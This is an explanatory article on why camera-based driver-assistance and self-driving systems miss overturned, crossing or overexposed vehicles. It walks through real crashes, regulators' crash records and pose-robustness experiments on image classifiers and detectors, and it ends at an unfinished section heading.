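# Why vision classifiers miss unusual vehicle poses and overexposed objects in autonomous driving

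## How a camera-based system decides that a vehicle is in its path

Many cars on sale today can steer, accelerate and brake on a motorway using cameras as their main, and sometimes only, source of information about the road ahead. A neural network, a program that has learned from large numbers of labelled images, searches each camera frame for vehicles, people and other obstacles. Other software then works out whether any of them is in the car's path and whether to brake. These systems have trouble with vehicles that lie on their side or stand across the road, because they look unlike most vehicles in the training images. They also have trouble with vehicles so brightly lit that their outlines disappear from the picture. Either or both of these problems may have been involved in a 2020 crash in Taiwan.

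### The crash on National Highway 1

Early on 1 June 2020, a delivery truck rolled over on the southbound side of Taiwan's National Highway 1 and came to rest across two lanes, with its roof facing oncoming traffic. A white Tesla Model 3 then hit the roof in clear daylight, at about 110 km/h according to its driver. Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020) puts the rollover at 6:35 and the impact at 6:44. According to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*, the fire service received reports of an accident between a truck and a sedan at 6:40, so at least one of these times is wrong by a few minutes. Neither driver was seriously injured.

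The truck driver had walked back 25 to 30 metres to warn traffic, and had to jump aside. Video shows white smoke coming off the Tesla's tyres as it reaches the spot where he had been standing. Its driver braked there, far too late to stop. At 110 km/h (about 30.6 metres per second), a car braking hard on a dry road, at say 8 metres per second squared, needs 30.6² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 58 metres, to stop. Full braking over the last 25 to 30 metres could at best have slowed the car to roughly 80 km/h.

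The driver told police he had expected the car to detect obstacles and slow down by itself. He said he had turned on Autopilot, Tesla's package of functions that keep the car in its lane and at a set speed. Nobody outside Tesla seems to have confirmed this. Autoblog's *Watch a Model 3 drive straight into a flipped semi on a Taiwan highway* (2020) relied on a translated news report that mentioned only a "vehicle assist system", and does not identify which function he had switched on.

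One Tesla owner quoted by Taiwan News guessed that the sensors could not detect the odd shape of an overturned truck. Templeton (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot slams into truck; this one is strange*, similarly writes that vision software recognises what it has trained on, and that Tesla's had probably trained very little on trucks lying sideways. Other owners blamed the truck's white paint or the reflection of the sun. Templeton also reports that simulations of the crash by the company Cognata suggested the camera exposure was set too bright, which would have turned the white truck into a featureless blob. He adds that only Tesla's video logs could confirm this.

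A SemiWiki commentary published the next day argued that the sun was to the driver's left and should not have mattered. That is a reasonable argument against direct glare in the lens as an explanation, but a much weaker one against overexposure of the truck, because a white panel lit from the side can still reflect a lot of light towards the camera.

Another explanation is that the fault occurred later in the process. A car expert cited secondhand by Taiwan News said that Tesla's automatic system braked only for moving vehicles and would just give a warning for a stationary one. SemiWiki suggested that shrubbery on the central barrier had interfered with the car's radar.

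The car did not brake for the man standing in the road either, and an unfamiliar view alone does not easily explain that. He was upright, and pedestrians are among the things such software trains on most. Templeton therefore wonders whether Autopilot was on, though he thinks it probably was. He also points out that Tesla's separate emergency braking normally stays on even when Autopilot is off.

Investigators could distinguish between these accounts with a perception log, the stored frame-by-frame output of the software that interprets the camera images, but none appears to have been made public. On the day after the crash, CleanTechnica's *The Latest “My Tesla Ran Into A Really Big Truck While On Autopilot” Kerfuffle* (2020) reported that nobody had analysed the car's "black box". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 218*, a public record of the crash, is based on three press articles. The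 video shows that the car did not slow in time, but it would look the same whether the software never detected the truck, detected it and discarded the detection, or kept the detection and did not brake.

### From light to image

Those possibilities correspond to different steps between the lens and the brakes. Manufacturers rarely publish their full designs, and some newer systems combine several of these steps in one large network, but the conventional sequence still shows most clearly where a system can lose an object.

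Light from the truck first passes through the windscreen and the **lens**, which focuses it on the sensor. Dirt, condensation or a low sun can spread stray light across the picture and wash out an object before any electronic processing begins. An object also covers fewer pixels the farther away it is. One that is 2.5 metres wide and 100 metres away spans about 1.4 degrees, or some 37 pixels on a camera that spreads 1,280 pixels over a 50-degree view. A car at 110 km/h covers those 100 metres in 3.3 seconds.

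The camera's sensor converts the light falling on each pixel into a number, up to a fixed maximum (4,095 in a 12-bit sensor). A pixel at this maximum is *saturated*, or clipped, and brighter light doesn't change its reading. If the sunlit roof of a truck and the bright sky behind it both read 4,095, the edge between them is lost, and no later processing step can recover it from that frame.

How easily a camera overexposes an object depends partly on its sensor's *dynamic range*, the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image. Engineers give this in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 1,000 to 1 is 60 decibels and 1,000,000 to 1 is 120. It also depends on auto-exposure, the control loop that sets exposure time and gain from the brightness of earlier frames. A setting that suits dark tarmac may badly overexpose a white truck.

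**Image processing** software then reconstructs colour, suppresses noise and usually compresses the sensor's wide range of values into a narrower one. This stage can erase faint differences even where no pixel saturated. If the software maps 4,096 levels evenly onto 256, each group of sixteen neighbouring levels becomes one, so the seam between two roof panels that differed by ten levels in the raw data may disappear.

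### From image to detection

The processed image goes to the **detector**, a network that finds objects and gives each one a box, a class and a confidence score. A *classifier* only assigns a class, such as "truck", to a whole image or a region of it. It may be a separate network or part of a detector. The distinction matters for diagnosing failures, because a detector can fail in two ways that look the same to the driver. It may treat the region as background and draw no box, or it may draw a good box but assign the wrong class, for example by labeling a truck's roof as a road sign or a piece of wall.

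Both errors become more likely when the object is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the examples on which the network trained. A truck can be out of distribution because of its *pose*, which is how it is turned relative to the camera. Pose is described by three angles. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis, pitch about the side-to-side axis, and roll about the front-to-back axis. When a truck is driving ahead in the same lane, all three are near zero and the camera records its rear doors. At a yaw of 90 degrees, the truck stands across the road and shows its side. A truck that has tipped over has a roll of about 90 degrees. The Taiwan truck had both rotations. It lay on its side across the lanes, so its roof faced the traffic. Experiments are needed to measure how much such angles lower a detector's scores, because the crash provides no measurement of this.

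The detector usually produces far more boxes than there are objects, most of them with low scores. A **confidence threshold** clears them away: the software discards every detection that scores below it. Take an invented case. A truck lies on its side 100 metres ahead, and the detector draws a roughly correct box round it, labels it "truck" and gives it a score of 0.31. The threshold is 0.50. Since 0.31 is less than 0.50 the software deletes the box, and every later step proceeds as if the lane were empty. The network did respond to the truck, just too weakly. (A score of 0.31 should not be read as a 31% chance that a truck is there, either. Raw scores match real frequencies only if somebody has adjusted and checked them for it.)

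Setting the threshold at 0.30 would let the system detect the truck, but it would also accept every other box that scores above 0.30, which might include the shadow of a bridge with a score of 0.35. A car that brakes hard for shadows on a motorway endangers the people behind it. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has asked about this trade-off as part of its investigation into how Tesla's more capable "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software performs in poor visibility. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in such conditions, and whether each one altered the number of real objects missed.

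The usual measure of misses is *recall*, the share of objects really present that the system detects:

recall = objects detected ÷ (objects detected + objects missed)

If a test set contains 200 overturned trucks and the detector draws a box that passes the confidence threshold around 130 of them, recall for overturned trucks is 130 ÷ 200, or 0.65. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce recall and may raise it, but it can also add false detections.

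### From detection to braking

A detection in one frame is weak evidence, so the software links detections from successive frames into tracks, each of which should follow one physical object. Tracking supplies speed and direction, which a single image does not contain, and filters out brief false detections. It can also filter out a real truck. Suppose the software confirms a track only when three of the last five frames hold a detection above 0.50, and the truck scores 0.31, 0.44, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.56 as the car approaches. Only two scores exceed the threshold, so the software does not confirm a track. At 20 frames a second, those five frames take a quarter of a second, in which a car at 110 km/h travels more than seven metres.

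Some crashes in the FSD investigation seem to involve failures at these steps. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA knows of incidents in which the system never detected a vehicle ahead and others in which it lost track of one. Never detecting a vehicle suggests a problem with the detector or its threshold, while losing track of one suggests a problem with tracking. But NHTSA was describing the system's behaviour from the outside, so its descriptions may not correspond to the modules in Tesla's software.

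**Fusion** combines the camera's tracks with data from any other sensors the car has, typically radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A second sensor can detect an object that the camera missed, but it can also prevent the car from braking for an object that the camera detected, if the software requires the sensors to agree. The Model 3 in Taiwan had radar, and by Templeton's reasoning the radar must have received strong reflections from the truck, but such systems often discount stationary objects because so much of the roadside is stationary. Tesla later dropped radar, switching to a vision-only system in 2021, according to NHTSA's letter.

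The last step is the **braking decision**. The software estimates the path the car will follow, checks whether a tracked object lies in it, and computes the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. This step can fail even when the truck has been detected accurately. Templeton notes that the road curved to the right at the crash site, so objects on the central barrier lay straight ahead of the car. Software that misjudges the curve may conclude that a truck in the lane is on the barrier. The braking rule may also exclude stationary obstacles, as the expert in the Taiwanese press claimed Tesla's did. Braking may also start too late. If emergency braking starts when the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds, a car at 110 km/h begins to brake 46 metres from the truck. It needs 58 metres to stop, so it hits the truck at about 50 km/h even though every earlier step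 worked perfectly.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

In the Taiwan crash, the driver was a further safeguard in case the software failed. *Driver assistance* covers systems that may steer, accelerate and brake at the same time but require a human to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In *driverless operation*, no human has that duty, and the system itself must deal with whatever the cameras miss, if only by stopping safely. The distinction is based on who must supervise, so it reveals little about how capable the software is. Product names are a poor guide to which category a system belongs in.

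Autopilot is driver assistance, so the Taiwan crash was a driver-assistance crash if the driver's account is right. An earlier crash with a truck in an unusual pose was one too. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla near Williston, Florida, struck an upright semitrailer that was crossing the highway at a yaw of roughly 90 degrees, and the Tesla's driver died. The evidence that Autopilot was on is stronger for this crash, since it doesn't rest on one person's account. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that data downloaded from the car showed Autopilot's cruise control and lane keeping in use. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) mentions a second fatal Autopilot crash in Florida with a crossing tractor-trailer.

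The nine crashes in the current FSD investigation, one of them fatal, also involve driver assistance, despite the name "Full Self-Driving". NHTSA's letter calls FSD (Supervised) a "partial automation system". It mentions FSD Unsupervised, the software in Tesla's robotaxi service, only briefly and as a separate system. The letter also reports that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system's ability to detect hazards, or that they were responsible for avoiding those hazards.

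## Finding in the logs where the object was lost

To work out which step lost an object, an investigator needs records that the car made before the crash. Cars keep several kinds of record, but only some include what the software recognised.

### What each record can show

Request 9 of NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla, part of the agency's investigation of FSD in poor visibility, can serve as a checklist of what to collect after a crash. It covers crashes in which FSD was on at any point from 15 seconds before impact. For each crash, NHTSA wants the file from the event data recorder (EDR), which stores speed, braking and similar signals around a crash, and the logs of the CAN bus, the shared wiring over which the car's control units exchange messages. It also wants video with and without annotations, a recreation of what the car's screen would have displayed, and a rendering of the path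 the software planned. The agency also asks for software versions, the speed at impact, the number of poor-visibility alerts, the time between the last alert and the crash, and the "PAR", presumably the police accident report.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open | In request 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and similar signals just before and during impact | What the cameras recorded and what the software recognised | Yes |
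| Vehicle bus logs | Steering, pedals, warnings, which functions were on, often the distance to a vehicle ahead | Why the software reported no vehicle ahead | Yes |
| Video | Whether and when the object was in view | What the sensor measured before image processing | Yes |
| Perception log | Boxes, classes, scores and tracks, frame by frame | Whether a missing object was faint or absent in the sensor data | In part, through annotated video, the recreated display and the planned path |
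| Raw frames with exposure settings | Pixel values, saturation, exposure time and gain | What the detector did with them | Not by name |
| Crash report to the regulator | Place, month, speed, whether the system was on, the maker's narrative | Nearly everything about perception | Report number only |

The EDR is the most common of these records but the least useful here. The US rule governing it dates from 2006 and defines 15 parameters. In its report on the Williston crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB judged those parameters inadequate even for working out whether the driver or the software was controlling a car.

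The two versions of the video are probably the most informative items on NHTSA's list. If a truck is clearly visible in the ordinary video but has no box around it in the annotated one, the software lost it at the detector or later. However, the annotated video may show only confirmed tracks, so a missing box could mean a weak detection, a discarded detection or a broken track.

The list does not name raw frames or exposure settings, though a catch-all item for other object-detection data might cover them. That matters in an investigation that includes glare, because video has already gone through image processing. A blank white patch may have been clipped in the sensor or flattened during processing, and it isn't always possible to tell which from the video alone.

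### How early the software had to recognise the object

The investigator also has to know which frames to examine. At motorway speed, a truck that the software first recognises 20 metres away is effectively missed.

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 metres per second) and its brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after the software confirms the obstacle. The car then slows at 6 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but gentler than the 8 assumed for the Taiwan crash.

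distance covered during the delay = 30.6 × 0.5 ≈ 15 metres

braking distance = 30.6² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 78 metres

total ≈ 93 metres

At 93 metres the car is about 3 seconds from the obstacle, so whether it can stop depends on the frames before that point. If the tracker also needs a quarter of a second of good detections to confirm an object, the first one has to come at about 100 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 130 km/h the total stopping distance is about 127 metres.

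Late confirmation can still reduce the impact speed. If the software confirms the truck at 60 metres, when the car needs 93 metres to stop, the car hits it at roughly 72 km/h instead of the 110 km/h it would reach the truck at without braking.

Real crashes often leave more time than this. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises the agency's review of crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. For 109 frontal collisions, analysts had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was 5 seconds or more in 59 of them, 2 to 5 seconds in 42, and under 2 seconds in 8. These figures suggest that few of the crashes involved obstacles that appeared too suddenly for anyone to react, although a hazard that a driver could see was not necessarily distinguishable in the camera's picture.

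### Five questions in order

The questions follow the path of the data from the sensor to the brakes.

1. *Is the object distinguishable in the raw frame?* The investigator compares the pixel values on the object with those around it. If both are at the maximum, the sensor was saturated, and the exposure time and gain will help to explain why. If the values are lower but blurred into one another, stray light, dirt or fog is more likely. If the object covers only a handful of pixels, it may simply have been too far away for that camera.

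2. *Is it distinguishable in the processed frame?* An edge that exists in the raw values and is missing from the picture the detector received points to image processing, for example the compression of the brightness range. A sensor with a wider dynamic range would not by itself cure that.

3. *Did the detector draw a box that fell below the confidence threshold?* A clear picture with a weak box, or no box, suggests that the object looked unfamiliar to the network. An unusual pose is one possible reason, but so is a rare type of vehicle or one that something else partly hides. A confident box with the wrong class belongs here too.

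4. *Did the track break?* Good detections in separate frames that the software never joined together suggest a fault in tracking, or in the way it combines cameras and other sensors. The signs are scores that hover around the threshold, a class that keeps changing, or a position that jumps from one camera to another.

5. *Was there a stable track but no braking?* In that case the software had found the object. The fault lies in predicting where the object would go, in deciding whether it was in the car's path, or in a braking rule that excludes vehicles of that kind.

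The third question can be hard to answer from a stored log, which may contain only the boxes that passed the threshold. If so, the investigator has to rerun the recorded frames through the same version of the software and save everything the detector produces.

The first fault in the sequence may not be the only one. Suppose a truck was saturated in the raw frame and the braking rule also excluded crossing vehicles. Better exposure alone would not have prevented the crash.

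### Two crossing trailers in Florida

The Williston crash of 2016 is the best-known case in which a manufacturer blamed the light. Tesla said in a blog post, quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, that neither its software nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against "a brightly lit sky". If that is right, the answer to the first or second question is no.

The crash happened at 4:36 on a clear afternoon, and the NTSB reported that the sun was high and behind the eastbound Tesla. A witness driving the other way, more nearly towards the sun, said glare was not a problem. As with the Taiwan truck, this evidence counts against glare in the lens but not against overexposure, since the sun would have lit the side of the trailer facing the car.

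The camera frames might have shown why the system missed the trailer, but nobody has them. The images investigators recovered from the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event. Tesla also supplied 53 recorded variables covering the 42 hours before the crash. According to these, the cruise control detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, so the system had been picking up ordinary traffic that day, but it detected none in the final 95 seconds. There is no record that it identified the trailer, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. That record would be missing whether the trailer was lost in a white sky or was sharp in the picture but not recognised by the detector.

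NTSB also concluded that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, so a better picture might not have saved the driver. Up to the 2016 model year, none of the companies NHTSA asked had designed its automatic emergency braking to brake for crossing traffic. In NHTSA's track tests, the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither it nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to a target that crossed in front of it.

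Almost three years later, a similar crash happened in the dark. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit the side of a semitrailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the time as 6:17 in the morning, four minutes before civil twilight began and 27 minutes before sunrise. There was no artificial lighting near the intersection. A brightly lit sky therefore played no part in this crash.

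The records from this crash were much better. Tesla gave investigators a 26-page EDR report, the car's data log, about six seconds of forward video, and still images from all eight cameras. The company told the NTSB that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" as an object or threat. No camera detection ever matched the radar data, and the emergency braking needed the two to agree. Tesla added that this braking was not designed for crossing traffic, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification.

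Taken at face value, these statements point to the third and fourth questions, and to another obstacle at the fifth. The cameras apparently produced some detections, but too intermittently to form a steady track. Even a steady track might not have been enough, because the system also needed a radar match, and Tesla had not built its braking function for this situation.

The car was travelling at 69 mph (111 km/h). Under the assumptions used above, the software had to confirm the truck about 95 metres away, or 3.1 seconds before impact, for the car to stop in time. Security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about 4 seconds before the crash, and the truck starting to cross only after that. The software therefore had less than a second to recognise that the truck was entering the lane. Braking later would have reduced the impact speed, but the car never braked.

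The Delray Beach crash weakens the glare explanation for Williston but does not disprove it. At Delray Beach, a Tesla failed to brake for a crossing trailer with no bright sky behind it, so a bright sky is not needed to explain the earlier crash. Both crashes involved a trailer seen side-on, moving across the road, and a braking system that its makers had not designed for crossing traffic. But the cars were different models, built about three years apart, and darkness can also hide a trailer, even one with reflective tape along its side. Overexposure may have contributed at Williston, but Tesla has not published the frames that would show it, and those frames may not exist if the investigators' account of the memory card is right.

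### An overturned truck and a crashed pickup in California

In a 2024 investigation, *Wall Street Journal* reporters tried to get around the lack of public records by matching crash reports from individual states with the partly redacted reports Tesla had sent to NHTSA. They pieced together 222 of more than 1,000 crashes, according to VoiceTube's transcript of the newspaper's video. A Tesla on Autopilot had veered suddenly in 44 of the 222, and had failed to stop or yield for an obstacle ahead in 31. The second group included the most serious injuries and deaths.

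These numbers cover only the crashes that reporters could match, which may differ from the rest, so they do not give a rate. "Failed to stop" describes what the car did, and a fault at any of the five steps could have caused it.

One of the deaths involved an overturned semi-truck. Steven Hendrickson's Model 3 was on Autopilot near Fontana, California, when it came upon the truck at about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021, and he died in the collision. The *Journal* obtained video and partial data and showed them to experts. One expert thought the system had never trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer and did not recognize it. The expert noted that the truck had some lights on, but in unusual positions.

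Tesla replied that the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun to brake before impact. The warnings concern the driver's attention, not what the software recognised. But if the car itself started braking, the software had by then registered something in its path, so the claim that it failed to recognise the truck should be narrowed to say that it recognised the truck too late.

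Both sides could be right. A detector might score an overturned trailer below the threshold until the trailer filled much of the picture. If that left half a second to brake at 6 metres per second squared, the car would slow by only about 11 km/h. To check whether this happened, an investigator would need the distance at which braking began and the detector's scores in the seconds before.

Notebookcheck's *Hacked Tesla FSD computers disclose alarming raw data on deadly Autopilot accidents* says that the car hit the overturned trailer at full speed. This seems to merge Fontana with another crash in the same investigation, which happened near Los Angeles, also in 2021. For that crash the *Journal* had a much rarer source, raw data that an anonymous hacker had extracted from the car. One of the Tesla's cameras detected a crashed pickup and another did not. The car got closer, still failed to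 recognise the obstacle, and hit it at full speed.

This rules out the possibility that the pickup was invisible to every camera. It suggests a fault in one camera's detector or in how the system combined the views from several cameras. John Bernal, who used to label images for Tesla, told the *Journal* that one possible cause was poor calibration, which could make a truck that stood on the ground in one camera's view appear six feet (1.8 metres) further forward or back, or floating in the air, in another's. Tesla fired Bernal in 2022 after he posted videos of Autopilot failures, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he is describing work he did himself.

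Teslas of that period had forward cameras with different ranges, and the cameras may have disagreed simply because a distant pickup covers more pixels in a long-range view than in a wide one. It is normal for only one camera to detect the pickup at first, but if the disagreement continues as the car gets closer, it is evidence of a fault. The *Journal*'s account suggests that the failure did continue, but does not give the distances or scores needed to check this.

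### Detected but not avoided

Two cases involving vehicles built to drive themselves show why an investigator should not stop once a detection turns up in the log.

The first is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle hit in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The vehicle had lidar and radar as well as cameras, and a human operator who was supposed to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is unusually useful because investigators could follow how the software's label for her changed:

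- At 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected her. Its first label was "vehicle", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported.
- Over the next few seconds, the label alternated between vehicle, bicycle and "other".
- At 1.5 seconds, with Herzberg partly in its lane, the system planned to steer around what it took to be an unmoving object, according to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the case.
- At 1.2 seconds, it identified a bicycle moving into its path. By then, KPBS (2019) reported, it was too late to brake safely and avoid her.

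The vehicle approached the site at 45 mph (72 km/h). Assuming the same braking and delay as before, it needed about 44 metres to stop, so it had to detect Herzberg at least 2.2 seconds before impact. It detected her more than 4.4 seconds before impact.

The fault was mainly in tracking. NTSB found that the system kept tracking her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. *Blind Spot* explains that each time the label changed, the software restarted her track and discarded her earlier positions, which could have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane. A log that recorded only whether the system had detected something would not have shown these failures.

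Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators that revised software would have identified her and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible given how early the system first detected her.

The second case concerns pose more directly. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo vehicle with no passengers hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was in the centre turn lane, and the pickup was at an angle behind it, partly in the next lane. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later another empty Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision.

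Waymo (2024) attributes both collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led its software to predict the pickup's movement wrongly. If so, the answer to the fifth question is yes, because the system had detected the pickup but predicted the wrong path for it. The company does not explain exactly how the mismatch caused the error. The software may have predicted that the pickup would travel roughly in the direction it was pointing, as nearly all vehicles do when they are not being towed.

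Two cars made the same mistake within minutes, which suggests a repeatable weakness rather than a chance error in one vehicle. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles, all of which it owned and had already updated, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* lists incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion as the safety risk but has only "NR" in the field for the cause. The diagnosis therefore depends on Waymo's own analysis of logs it has not published.

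An unusual pose can lead to a crash by causing an error either before or after detection, and the two kinds of error need different remedies. For example, more pictures of backwards-facing pickups might not have helped if the detector was already recognising them.

### What missing and redacted records prevent anyone from concluding

Since 2021, a Standing General Order has required US manufacturers to report certain crashes to NHTSA. A crash involving driver assistance must be reported if the system was on within 30 seconds of impact and either somebody was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* counts nearly 4,000 reports from Tesla, about 85% of the industry's total. Electrek acknowledges that Tesla probably also has the most miles driven with such systems, so the share alone does not show that its cars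 are more dangerous.

Tesla redacts the crash narrative in 99.9% of these reports, along with the software version and whether the system was supposed to operate on that road. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Tesla says it redacts this information because publishing it would harm the company financially.

The remaining details are the city, state, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and a time. Electrek matches these with local news reports, much as the *Journal* did. This can show that driver assistance was on in a crash that police had treated as ordinary, but not what the software recognised, or sometimes even which software it was. In a fatal crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, where a Tesla ran a stop sign, the reporters had to infer from the stop sign that the driver was probably using FSD.

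Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla is the only company to redact the details of all its robotaxi crashes, and mentions one in which a car driving straight hit a fixed object at 17 mph (27 km/h). The object may have been washed out in the image, unfamiliar to the classifier, tracked badly, or wrongly placed outside the car's path. Here too, nothing in the public record makes one explanation more likely than the others.

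Redaction keeps the details from the public. NHTSA can ask for more, but even it often has too little information. It classed 131 of the 956 crashes it reviewed as indeterminate. For a later group of 510 crashes, it relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and data logs for only some of them. Where these were unavailable, it assigned a confidence level to its judgement.

Some crashes never enter the data. A Tesla can report a crash automatically only if it has a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna, and the company mostly receives data for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in 18% of crashes that US police report.

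Outsiders also depend on the manufacturer to provide and interpret the data that does exist. After Williston, NTSB had to use Tesla's staff and software to read the car's data, and it concluded that nobody could verify such records without the manufacturer's involvement. The *Journal* reported in 2024 that Hendrickson's widow had not received the data from his car more than a year after her lawyers asked for it. Tesla said it was gathering the material.

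None of this shows whether the hidden records contain perception failures. People outside the companies can't tell how many of the thousands of reported crashes involved a vehicle that was overexposed or in an unusual pose. They also can't tell whether such crashes have become rarer, because that would require comparing software versions, which Tesla redacts.

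## Testing whether the vehicle's pose caused the miss

When a detector misses a truck in a clear logged image, or detects it with low confidence, an unusual pose is only one possible reason. To test whether pose was the cause, an investigator has to change only the pose and run the detector again. That is hard to do with real trucks on a motorway, so most of the evidence comes from computer-generated images.

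### Why an unusual pose can defeat a network

Vehicle poses in normal traffic differ mostly in yaw. Vehicles turn, cross and park at every angle to the camera, but nearly always on their wheels. Training images therefore contain many fronts, backs and sides, but few roofs, undersides or wheels in the air. Training adjusts a network until it classifies most of those images correctly, but does little to improve its accuracy on other kinds of images.

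The design of many networks doesn't make up for this. A *convolutional* network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. Take a filter with −1 in each cell of its top row, 0 in the middle row and 1 in the bottom row. It lies on a patch whose upper two rows are dark (value 10) and whose bottom row is bright (value 200):

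response = −(10 + 10 + 10) + (200 + 200 + 200) = 570

If the same edge appears 50 pixels further left, the response is still 570, so the network tolerates shifts in position. If the patch turns 90 degrees, each row becomes 10, 10, 200, and the response is −220 + 220 = 0.

Networks learn filters for edges in every direction, so one unresponsive filter does little harm. The problem is in later layers, which respond to arrangements of parts, such as a large box above two dark circles. A truck on its side may still show the box and the circles, but in an arrangement that was rare in training. If it lies across the road with its roof towards the camera, its wheels may be hidden.

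A shortage of training examples probably explains more of these misses than convolution's lack of built-in tolerance for rotation, though. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 image classifiers, including vision transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another instead of sliding filters across it. The type of network made little difference compared with the amount of training data, and the best networks had learned from hundreds of millions of images or more.

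A network may also rely on cues around the vehicle, such as wheels touching the road or a shadow underneath. Abbas and Deny found indirect evidence for this. When they rotated only the background and left the object upright, the weaker networks became less accurate, so those networks were using the surroundings to some extent. They did not specifically test wheels on a road.

### Wrong label, low score or no box

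An experiment on pose should record how the detector failed as well as how often, because a wrong label, a score below the threshold and a missing box have different consequences. Labelling an overturned truck "bus" may do no harm if the car brakes for both, but labelling it "billboard" could be fatal. Lowering the threshold can recover a detection that scored too low, but not a box the detector never produced.

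A classifier assigns a label to every image, so testing one cannot show when a detector would fail to draw a box around an object. Much of the best-known research on pose used classifiers, so its results should be applied to cars with some care.

### Thirty objects in random poses

In the most cited of these experiments, *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues used detailed 3D models of 30 objects that might appear in traffic, 20 of them vehicles. They rendered each object against a plain grey background in three million random poses, a million under each of three lighting settings. They then ran the images through Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

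Inception-v3 labelled a median of 3.09% of the images correctly, which is the source of the often repeated claim that it misclassified 97%. It was right for 3.48% of the school bus images, 1.27% of the trailer truck images and 0.86% of the pickup images. When the same objects stood upright at ordinary distances and only their yaw changed, the classifier was right 83% of the time, so poor rendering does not explain the low accuracy.

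The 97% reflects more than the effect of rotation, however. The researchers also varied the object's position and distance at random, so it was often very small or very close. The classifier had to pick the exact class out of 1,000, so calling a minibus a minivan counted as an error.

A second experiment isolated the angles better. For each object, the researchers took 100 poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and changed one value at a time. Across the objects, a new random roll caused an error in a median of 81% of cases, a new pitch in 83%, and a new yaw in 69%. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. Yaw caused the fewest errors, as one would expect if training images vary mostly in yaw, but the gap is modest. The starting poses were not necessarily upright, which may have narrowed the gap.

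For comparison, Inception-v3 was wrong on only 4% or 5% of the images of three footballs, which look much the same from every side. It was wrong on nearly half the images of a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, though it often chose a sensible alternative such as "golf ball". Rotation seems to cause the most errors when it changes what the camera can record of the object.

Alcorn and colleagues also conclude that lighting made little difference, because accuracy typically varied by no more than 2.29 percentage points between the bright, medium and dark settings. But median accuracy was only about 3%, so a change in lighting could hardly have lowered it further. The result is therefore little evidence of how bright light affects the classification of a vehicle in a familiar pose.

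#### From classifier to detector

The test most relevant to driving used YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs from Inception-v3. For each of 13 objects, the researchers chose 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. YOLOv3 also failed on 75.5% of them. Because Inception-v3 had already misclassified all of these poses, this figure does not estimate how often YOLOv3 fails on poses in general.

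The average also understates the problem for vehicles. YOLOv3 correctly identified 70% of the difficult poses of a pair of jeans and 67% of those of an umbrella, but an average of only about 9% for the six vehicles in the test. It identified the trailer truck in 26 of 1,350 images and the school bus in 4 of 1,350. It was right all 36 times when the same two vehicles were shown upright at 12 yaw angles and three distances.

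The published figures do not separate wrong labels from missing boxes, so in some of these images YOLOv3 may have drawn a correct box around the truck but given it the wrong label.

Two other image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, failed on more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, so a second network of this kind would have been almost no use as a backup. All three had been trained on the same photographs and apparently had the same gaps.

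Alcorn and colleagues then trained AlexNet on some of the difficult images. Its error rate on the 30 objects it had trained on fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. This small gain suggests that the network mostly learned those particular 3D models rather than what a truck looks like from below.

### Newer networks, one axis at a time

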